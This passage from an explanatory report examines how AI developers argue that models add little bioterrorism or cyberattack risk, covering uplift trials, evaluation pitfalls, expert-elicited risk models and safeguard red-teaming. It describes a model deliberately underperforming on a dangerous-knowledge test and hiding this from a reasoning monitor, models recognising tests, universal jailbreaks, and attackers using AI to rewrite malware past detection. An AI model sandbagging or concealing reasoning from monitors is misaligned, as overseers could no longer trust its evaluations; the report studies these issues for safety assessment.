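The researchers also combined the results from all tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely for those participants using those models.

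People struggled to get good help from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Better models or more experienced users might therefore produce a different result.

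Participants mostly used models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer biology tools make fewer errors and people are learning to use AI better. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

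### What the other trials add

AI helped novices far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

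The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. A trial with people may therefore underestimate the danger if an attacker can hand the task to an agent. It may also overestimate the danger, because some of the novices already had experience testing AI models or writing prompts.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials that recruit only novices could miss the people AI helps most.

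Most other trials have been too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies since 2023, including laboratory trials with eight and ten people. In the ten-person trial, the AI group seemed to do better, but there were too few participants to be sure. Trials this small can't support an inability argument, because they would probably show no significant difference even if the model helped a lot.

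A more recent trial has the same weakness. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection compared its model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, so the trial measured marginal risk, not the total help Beam could give. The results were not statistically significant, the trial covered one pathogen, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

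### How a low score can mislead

Refusals are a common cause of low scores. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's danger level of 80%. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted each refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two. An inability argument has to rest on the higher score, or on a test of a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because refusals are a safeguard that an attacker may get round.

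Testers may also give the model too little time or too few tools. The security company Irregular had Astra attack real software and hardware without access to the public internet, and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and as many as 64 helper agents, and it broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The targets may have differed in difficulty, but a developer with only Irregular's result could have argued that the model was incapable of such attacks.

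The result of the browser test also depended on when testers stopped. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official version, so testers who stopped after 40 hours would have recorded a failure. OpenAI therefore treats its evaluation results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

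A low score may also come from a flaw in the test. OpenAI asked Astra which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Only one was correct, but the model wasn't told this. Astra scored 0%, and the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random should score about 20%, so Astra's zero may be due to how it interpreted the question rather than a lack of knowledge about proteins. OpenAI has retired the test, mainly because some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software that there was only one right answer.

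Tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. A saturated test can't distinguish a model slightly above the danger level from one far above it. For this reason, OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag exercises, the kind of test that Goemans and colleagues chose for their 2024 template. It is also considering retiring two of its four tests of whether a model could help a novice with biological weapons. Developers can write harder tests, but they then have to show again that the tests are good stand-ins and that the danger levels are set correctly.

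Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of this, and that it mattered less for misuse than for other risks. OpenAI has since tested this directly. When it told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI then told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time.

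Astra did this because its testers told it to, so the experiment isn't evidence that the model hides its abilities unprompted. It didn't conceal its reasoning when OpenAI told it only that a monitor was watching. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform, so a developer can no longer cite the absence of suspicious reasoning as strong evidence that a low score is genuine.

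A model would need to recognise a test before it could behave differently in one. Anthropic expects that both the ordinary version of Opus 4.6 and the version it trained to refuse less can recognise test scenarios at a "low but nontrivial" rate. Further training on correct answers offers some protection, because learning from examples that demonstrate an ability would make it hard for a model to keep hiding that ability. Goemans and colleagues warn that this can fail if the examples are poor or the model has a better method that the testers didn't think of.

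Finally, an accurate score can become misleading a year later if people have built better agents around the model, connected it to specialist software or discovered more effective prompts. A developer can allow for such improvements by leaving a margin below the danger level, and can repeat the tests when the improvements exceed that margin.

### Where developers still rely on inability

In February 2026, Anthropic still argued purely from inability for several cheaper or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, saying they would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. Scores were sometimes close to the level considered dangerous. On one long virology task, Haiku 4.5's best score in five attempts was 0.76, and the danger level was 0.8.

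The argument has since become harder to make, even for cheap models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as having High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The table shows what the developers claimed for some of their more recent models.

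| Harm | Model | Does the developer claim inability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A novice makes a known biological or chemical weapon | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 | No |
| A novice makes a known biological or chemical weapon | Claude Sonnet 5 | Partly: Anthropic considers the help limited, but is uncertain |
| Experts develop a new kind of biological weapon | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes |
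| A cyberattack on well-defended systems | GPT-6 Astra | No |

A developer may give up an inability claim without having shown that the model is dangerous. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it applied its High safeguards for biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It still calls the same decision for Astra precautionary and says that further laboratory trials might change it. Tests can't settle the question for a wide range of models between those that are clearly too weak and those that are clearly dangerous.

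OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, written before Astra's release, said that the company could not rule out the highest level of cybersecurity danger. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached this level. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

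Anthropic gives nuclear and radiological threats less attention than biological ones because difficulty getting materials holds attackers back more than lack of knowledge does. Even a model that knows a great deal of physics may be unable to supply those materials.

The most important remaining inability claim concerns new biological weapons. OpenAI tested Astra on four tasks that involved predicting the results of unpublished or specialist experiments, and it scored below the danger level on all four. Its closest result was 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, against a danger level of 0.600. OpenAI argues that predicting how small changes affect a protein, one of the four tasks, is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably can't do the harder task. This is the right form for an inability argument, but a team of experts might not need accurate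 predictions if it could try many designs in a laboratory. A low score would then be much weaker evidence of inability. OpenAI calls the danger levels preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Anthropic's version of the claim has become less certain. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic judged, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 still couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop such weapons. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of that decision, found that Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May, before it released either model.

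The two companies therefore rely on the model's inability to help an attacker for the harm that is hardest to test. Experts can use the history of known weapons to list the steps in making them and judge whether a test resembles those steps, but nobody can do this with confidence for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. For new kinds of cyberattack, the template proposed watching for trouble and withdrawing the model if it appeared. That is much less reassuring in biology, because withdrawing a model would not stop a pathogen that somebody had already released.

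## How are test results turned into an estimate of risk?

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, but a safety case has to reach a claim about harm. A score of 63% on a laboratory test doesn't tell anyone how many people might die. To get from one to the other, analysts estimate each link in a chain:

> expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

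The simplest calculation of uplift assumes that the model changes only an attack's chance of success. In the earlier example, that change raised expected deaths from two a year to three. If the model also encouraged a second group to attempt the same attack, which no test of the model would reveal, expected deaths would rise to six a year, and the uplift would be four deaths a year instead of one.

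Some of these links have much better evidence than others. Capability evaluations and uplift trials mainly help estimate how much AI changes the chance of success. Analysts estimate the number of attempts and the chance of success without AI from past attacks, which are plentiful in cybercrime but very rare in bioterrorism. Harm per success is often easier to estimate, since natural epidemics give some idea of what a deliberate one might do. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) add that AI's contribution is hard to quantify because biological data are uncertain, environments differ, and laboratory work involves hands-on knowledge.

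### GovAI's estimate for bioterrorism

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated every link for one kind of attack. In this attack, one to five people acting on their own make a known virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

Righetti compared the existing risk with the risk if an AI model crossed two thresholds. A randomised trial would have to show that the model enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. People would also have to write attack plans with the model's help that expert judges rated as satisfactory. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no effect that large, but it tested models that are now old.

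The table gives Righetti's central estimates for people with biology PhDs and for science graduates, with his grade for the evidence. He also included about 200 million people with less training.

| Link | Without the AI | With the AI | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with the training and money | 150,000 PhDs, 20 million graduates | The same | High |
| Chance of making the virus in a laboratory | PhDs 20%, graduates 1% | PhDs 40%, graduates 11% | Low |
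| Chance of overcoming other obstacles, such as detection | PhDs 65%, graduates 26% | The same | Medium |
| Attempts per year per million capable people | PhDs 0.3, graduates 0.03 | PhDs 0.3, graduates 0.06 | Low |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

Righetti gave each input a range and ran 100,000 simulations. The median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% a year to about 1%, and median expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000. At $8.75 million a life, the extra 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion a year. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, the total was about 50,000 deaths a year. All these figures assume that nobody adds safeguards.

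The 90% ranges run from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year without the AI and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. Ranges this wide also matter for the headline figures, which are medians and so don't reflect how bad the worst cases are. If the uncertainty is log-normal, a common assumption for estimates that may be wrong by a large factor in either direction, the average is about four times the median. Expected deaths would then be about 8,000 a year without the AI and nearly 60,000 with it, an uplift of about 50,000 instead of 12,000. A safety case that sets a limit on expected harm should use the average.

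Degree statistics and the history of epidemics support the first and last rows of the table. The rows between them depend largely on judgement and loose comparisons. Righetti estimated how often lone attackers overcome practical obstacles by looking at terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical and biological weapons, plots against American presidents, and large heists. He based his estimate of how many people would try on about two comparable cases in 30 years. Forecasters who answered that second question for science graduates gave figures ranging from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year.

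An assumption about motive also has a large effect. Righetti assumed that people without a biology PhD would be twice as likely to attempt an attack once AI had improved their chances of success. If they were no more likely to attempt one, the increase in risk on his central estimates would be about fourfold instead of sevenfold. A capability evaluation can't test this assumption.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians were 2,000 deaths a year without the AI and 8,000 with it. They had read a draft of Righetti's estimates first, so their apparent agreement with those estimates was not independent. The medians for the six experts alone were 5,000 and 7,000, an increase of 2,000 rather than 6,000.

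Even an estimate this rough can settle some questions. Righetti puts the increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic at about one percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10. The bottom of that range is 10,000 times the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration, so a model with these abilities and no safeguards would exceed the limit anywhere in the range. Showing that the risk is acceptably low is much harder, because the top of the range would have to fall below the limit.

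### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, takes a similar approach to cyberattacks. It models nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and measures the harm in dollars. It also splits each attack into the steps an attacker must complete, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and multiplies together the chances of success at each step.

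Multiplying the steps' chances of success shows where help from AI would matter most. Suppose an attack has three steps, with chances of success of 80%, 50% and 5%. The whole attack then has a 2% chance of success. An AI model that made the first step certain would raise the overall chance to only 2.5%, whereas one that raised the last step from 5% to 20% would raise it to 8%.

The researchers connected the scenarios to test results by asking experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part, and these nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each number, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their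 reasons in an online workshop and answered again. With ten numbers and five tasks for each, an expert might make 50 judgements per round.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. They disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every task. When the researchers combined the answers into a distribution for total risk, a minority of very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the distribution.

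Because the process took so much of the experts' time, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. They compared the simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

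The best AI of October 2025 appeared to raise the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. This drop was partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded some of the baseline's worst cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

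The figures are also out of date. At the time, the best AI solved 55% of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks, a set of capture-the-flag exercises like those OpenAI has since retired. The estimates for an AI model that solves every task are now more relevant, and the experts disagreed most about these.

An earlier study of the method, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), defends the reliance on experts by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is imperfect because people who misuse AI, unlike the parts of a power plant, may change their behaviour in response to a published risk estimate.

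### Why attackers differ from failing valves

An attacker looks for the weakest point, studies the defences, and can wait for a good moment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the usual methods for assessing risk in engineered systems can therefore give bad advice about terrorism. They criticise a formula favoured by the US Department of Homeland Security, which multiplies the probability of an attack, its chance of success and its consequences, much like the chain above. If defenders rank the likely attacks and guard against the first on the list, an attacker who learns of the ranking may choose another, so acting on the ranking can make it wrong.

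A standard risk analysis can mislead even if it stays secret. In one example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each attack to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's better choice, so under a standard analysis the defender would spend everything on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, whereas splitting the money saves 576,000. A person misusing a chatbot can do this kind of research easily, by trying out many requests before committing to a plan.

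Historical data can be just as misleading. Brown and Cox invented these records of past attacks:

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is easier for both groups, but A looks more dangerous in the totals because elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who saw only the totals would strengthen the defences against A and push attackers towards B, where each group succeeds about twice as often. If AI gave ordinary attackers elite skills, their attacks using B would succeed nine times out of ten.

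Defenders of probabilistic analysis reply that it is still useful. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concluded that event trees alone can't model terrorism, because terrorists make intelligent decisions. A commentary, *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, disputed that report's view of probabilistic analysis and argued that the method helps to quantify the risk. The commentary defines the method broadly enough to include decision trees, which Brown and Cox also accept if they model what the attacker may learn, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Merrick and Parnell (2011) explain in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* that terrorists' decisions can be treated either as uncertainties for the defender or as choices by the attacker.

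Ezell, one of the analysts Brown and Cox had criticised, objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. Ezell also complained that their examples were toy examples. Brown and Cox replied that a single counterexample disproves a general rule. That is true, but one counterexample doesn't show how often the rule fails in practice.

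Murray and colleagues recommend using their models to set priorities rather than to forecast. That use seems reasonable for measures that work whichever route an attacker takes, such as good backups, which limit the damage from most ransomware attacks. It is riskier for measures that block only one route, because a model of a single scenario won't show attackers switching to another.

### Specifying the attacker instead

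Nuclear security largely avoids estimating how likely an attack is. Governments set a design basis threat, a mostly secret description of the attackers that a site must be able to withstand, including their numbers, weapons, skills and any help from insiders. A hypothetical example is six people with explosives and an accomplice on the staff. The operator must show, partly through mock attacks, that its barriers and guards would stop such a group. As in the design-basis analysis of accidents, the operator assumes that the event has begun instead of estimating its likelihood.

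An AI developer could specify an attacker, such as a novice with $30,000 and six months, and test whether that person could get dangerous help from the model. Other people can check this more easily than an estimate of expected deaths. But the result covers only attackers with no more skill, money or time than the one specified, and choosing those limits requires at least a rough judgement about who is likely to attempt misuse. The test also doesn't estimate expected harm, so it can't by itself show that a model adds less than a stated amount of harm.

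### Checking the estimates against recorded misuse

Real cases offer a partial check on the estimates for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and used AI at every stage. If a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. In another case, criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters collective used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

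These cases fit poorly with some of SaferAI's estimates. The simulated experts expected the AI of 2025 to hinder state espionage slightly, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of extra risk in any of the nine scenarios. But Anthropic saw a state-linked group automate much of its work, and it considers speed and scale central to what AI adds. The comparison is imperfect because some of the AI models in these cases were probably newer than those the estimates covered, and nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without them. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be wary of the eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts.

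The cases also show how quickly methods spread. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it had found the same method in use among every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that did much of the same work. An estimate that assumed a constant number of capable attackers would have been out of date within a year.

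Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it can see only what people do with its own models. Calculating a success rate would require counting the failures too, so these cases aren't enough. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. That rise is evidence about the number of attempts, but it doesn't show how many of them would have happened without AI.

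For biological catastrophes, there are almost no incidents to count. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, but highly capable models have existed for only a short time. By the rule of three, two years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate as high as 1.5 a year. Two such years also cannot distinguish between Righetti's estimates of the yearly risk, because they would have a 99.7% chance of occurring if the risk were 0.15% and a 97.9% chance if it were 1.05%. Bringing the upper bound down to 1% a year would take about 300 years without an epidemic, and the models, safeguards and attackers would have to stay the same throughout.

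Failed and abandoned attempts would be more informative, because there should be many more of them, but many never become public. Righetti counted about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

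## How can a developer argue that safeguards keep the risk low?

Righetti estimated the risk from bioterrorism assuming no safeguards. Developers do add safeguards to their strongest models, but a list of refusals, classifiers and bans doesn't show how much harm they prevent. Clymer and colleagues gave an example in 2025 of one way to show this. Their imaginary developer has found that its model could meaningfully help novices along one route to large-scale harm, so it can't make an inability argument. It argues that the safeguards slow novices down so much that most will give up before they succeed.

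### Measuring the delay

The developer starts with a safeguard evaluation. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attack, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. They don't show the requests to the team that builds the safeguards, because that team might tune the safeguards to block these requests and little else. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the experts can substitute milder ones, but the developer must then show that its safeguards respond to both kinds in the same way.

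The developer then pays a red team to try to get the requests answered despite the safeguards. It hires contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, gives them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors can't own shares in the company, because they would then profit from failing. They may word the requests however they like, take them in any order, and use any resource that a novice could get. The developer also offers bounties to the public.

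A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Testers see their scores and can try again. A real attacker has no grader and may lose weeks by following a wrong answer. The test is therefore easier than the real task, so it errs toward overstating the risk.

Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. One tester might get two requests answered in 20 hours and ten in 100 hours. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them beyond the length of the test. Clymer and colleagues admit that extrapolating is difficult, which is one reason they want testing to continue after release.

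The developer measures the effect of account bans separately, because testers who were actually banned would spend much of their time opening new accounts. It tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team works out the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. If a new account takes 15 hours to open, a tester who needed 100 hours and would have lost four accounts gets a recorded time of 160 hours. The testers can't use illegal methods, so experts have to estimate how much time those methods would save.

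The test also has to adjust the timing of repairs. The imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests fulfilled before the next update, whereas a novice working on a weapon could use only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore also makes repairs after every three fulfilled requests. This assumes the experts are right that a novice gains nothing from a fourth answer on the same day. That may be reasonable for laboratory work, but an AI agent carrying out a cyberattack could use far more answers a day.

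### The claims and the three policies

The developer combines these results with other evidence in a tree of claims. In outline:

- **Top claim:** with its safeguards, the model adds no more than the stated amount of risk.
  - It could add more only by helping novices along the chosen route. *Evidence: expert assessment of capability evaluations.*
  - The safeguards and the developer's policies keep the risk on that route below the limit.
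    - The evaluation doesn't overstate the safeguards.
      - The requests represent what attackers would ask. *Evidence: expert assessment.*
      - The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use. *Evidence: a comparison of the two.*
      - The testers are at least as able as novice attackers, with equal resources and good reasons to try. *Evidence: their credentials, pay and access.*
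      - The model behaves in the test as it does in use. *Evidence: arguments that it has neither the motive nor the ability to do otherwise.*
    - The calculation of risk errs on the side of caution. *Evidence: expert assessment.*
    - Even if the safeguards suddenly fail, the risk will stay below the limit for at least a month. *Evidence: simulations.*
    - The developer will correct the problem within that month. *Evidence: its written policies.*
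  - The safeguards will stay in place. *Evidence: the same policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them.*

The argument relies on three policies. The developer tests the model before release and releases it only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps testing while the model is in use, giving testers months to search for ways around the safeguards and letting them follow what attackers share online. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

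Clymer and colleagues give two different starting points for that month. In their summary of the case, it starts when the developer sees the risk rising towards the limit. In the full version, it starts when the developer identifies a risk above the limit. If that means the current risk, not a forecast, the developer could leave the risk above the limit for a month without breaking the policy.

Much of the tree depends on expert assessment or on the developer's promises. A policy shows what a company intends to do under pressure, but a record of doing it would be better evidence. Clymer and colleagues suggest rehearsing the response before release. The claim about the model's behaviour has also become harder to support. It rests partly on the argument that models can't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, but GPT-6 Astra has since hidden deliberate underperformance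 when told to. This doesn't affect the argument that a model has no motive to help novices build weapons.

### From delay to expected harm

Knowing that it takes 160 hours to get ten answers doesn't settle whether the model is safe to release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to write it, explains that developers need a threshold for such measurements that corresponds to a level of risk. Clymer and colleagues make the connection with an uplift model:

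> U = R(post) − R(none)

Here U is the uplift, R(post) is the yearly risk when the model is available with safeguards, and R(none) is the yearly risk without the model. Each risk is the product of attempts, damage and the chance of success, as in Righetti's calculation, except that the chance of success is averaged over the different lengths of time that people keep trying.

If *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* is the distribution of attempts by duration, the average chance of success is ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long people persist, and the chance of success without AI. They use capability evaluations to estimate the chance of success with an unguarded model.

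Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Suppose an attack needs answers to 30 requests and the attacker can use one answer a day. With an unguarded model, this takes 30 days. If the testers' curves suggest that getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. In symbols:

> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The attacker makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per day and spends time *E(r)* evading the safeguards. The attacker's chance of success is *p_pre* with the unguarded model and *p_post* with the guarded one.

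Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack. Eight stop after one month and two after six. Without safeguards on the model, each person's chance of success is 0 after half a month, 0.001 after one month, 0.005 after three and 0.02 after six. The safeguards double the time needed, so someone who spends six months with the safeguarded model gets only as far as they would have in three months without safeguards.

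| | No AI | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success after one month | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Chance of success after six months | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Expected successes a year | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| Uplift, in successes a year | | 0.046 | 0.008 |

For the guarded model, the expected number of successes is 8 × 0 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.010. The safeguards reduce the uplift by 83%, from 0.046 to 0.008. If each success kills 1,000 people, the guarded model adds eight expected deaths a year instead of 46. Whether eight expected deaths a year is acceptable depends on the limit in the top claim.

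Equation 2 in the paper, the formula for R(none), mistakenly uses the success curve for the unguarded model instead of the curve without AI, which the definitions require. Anyone who followed the printed formula here would subtract 0.048 from 0.010 and conclude that releasing the guarded model prevents 0.038 successful attacks a year.

Doubling the time reduces the number of successes by almost 80% because the chance of success rises steeply with time, quadrupling between the third month and the sixth. If it rose in a straight line from zero, doubling the time would only halve the number of successes. The shape of the curve therefore matters as much as the delay, but the developer has far less evidence about it, because testers can measure how long it takes to get an answer but can't run hundreds of real attempts at mass murder to see how the chance of success grows.

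### What happens if the assumptions are wrong

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their model's assumptions are false, but think a developer can make them all conservative. The next table shows the invented example with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | Expected successes a year with the guarded model | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| The model's release doubles the number of attempts | 0.020 | 0.018 |
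| Half of those who would have stopped after one month continue for six | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| In one year out of ten, a shared jailbreak removes the safeguards for everyone | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Attackers evade the safeguards twice as fast as the testers did | 0.023 | 0.021 |

The uplift model uses the same number of attempts with and without AI, but a helpful AI model might encourage more people to try, as Righetti assumed for people without a PhD, or lead them to persist because they seem to be making progress. Safeguards might discourage people, especially if they fear that the company will report them to the police. Testers can't measure any of these effects. The developer can be cautious by using a high number of attempts for the guarded model, but it must not use the same high number for the world without AI, because that would raise the figure it subtracts.

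The model also treats attempts as independent, but separate attackers can use the same jailbreak if somebody posts it online. The average tester is then a poor guide to the risk, because one exceptional person can find a jailbreak that everybody else can use. In the example, a shared jailbreak in one year out of ten raises the uplift by almost half, and all of the extra risk falls in the year when the jailbreak is shared.

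The last row of the table, which assumes the chance of success rises linearly between the given points, shows why the testers' ability matters. If attackers need only half as much time to evade the safeguards, the uplift is more than two and a half times as high. Using well-paid, highly credentialed testers reduces this danger when the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. It offers much less reassurance about a state or an experienced criminal group, which the example leaves out.

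Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers put the same requests to the guarded model, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded one. A real attacker could skip a request that the safeguards block well and look for the answer elsewhere. When safeguards are very strong, the assumption can push the estimated risk below the risk without AI. If safeguards made everything take 12 times as long, an attacker who spent six months would get only as far as they would in half a month with the unguarded model, and the formula would give them no chance of success. But they could stop using the model and still have the 0.001 chance they had without any AI. A cautious developer should therefore never let the guarded curve fall below the curve without AI.

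Representative requests are also hard to choose when there are many ways to cause harm, as in cybercrime. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. This inference holds only if the safeguards are at least as strong for the other tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that safeguard coverage could be patchy even within one kind of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

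### If the safeguards suddenly fail

The developer can safely take a month to respond only if the risk rises slowly enough after the safeguards fail. To check this, Clymer and colleagues simulated many attempts that began at random times, then supposed that a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless. From then on, each simulated attacker continued from where they were, progressing as fast as they would with an unguarded model. With the paper's illustrative settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit.

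The same calculation explains the delay in the invented example. Someone who has spent five months with the guarded model when the safeguards fail has made as much progress as they would have made in two and a half months with an unguarded model. A month later, they have made three and a half months' worth of unguarded progress, and their chance of success is about 0.0075. Only people who start after the safeguards fail can make six months of unguarded progress, which takes them six months.

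| Months since the safeguards failed | Expected successes a year, at the current rate | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

If the limit on uplift were 0.03, the developer would have nearly three months to act, but if it were 0.02, the risk would cross it in just under a month and a one-month policy would be too slow. A developer therefore needs its own estimate and can't copy the three-month figure from the paper. A lower starting risk gives the developer more time.

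The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. If news of it doubled the number of people starting an attempt, the rate after one month would be 0.031 successes a year instead of 0.023. The simulation also measures the developer's response time from when the safeguards fail, but the developer can't respond until it notices the failure. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret might use it for two months before a tester finds the same weakness, and a one-month repair would then take up the rest of the three months.

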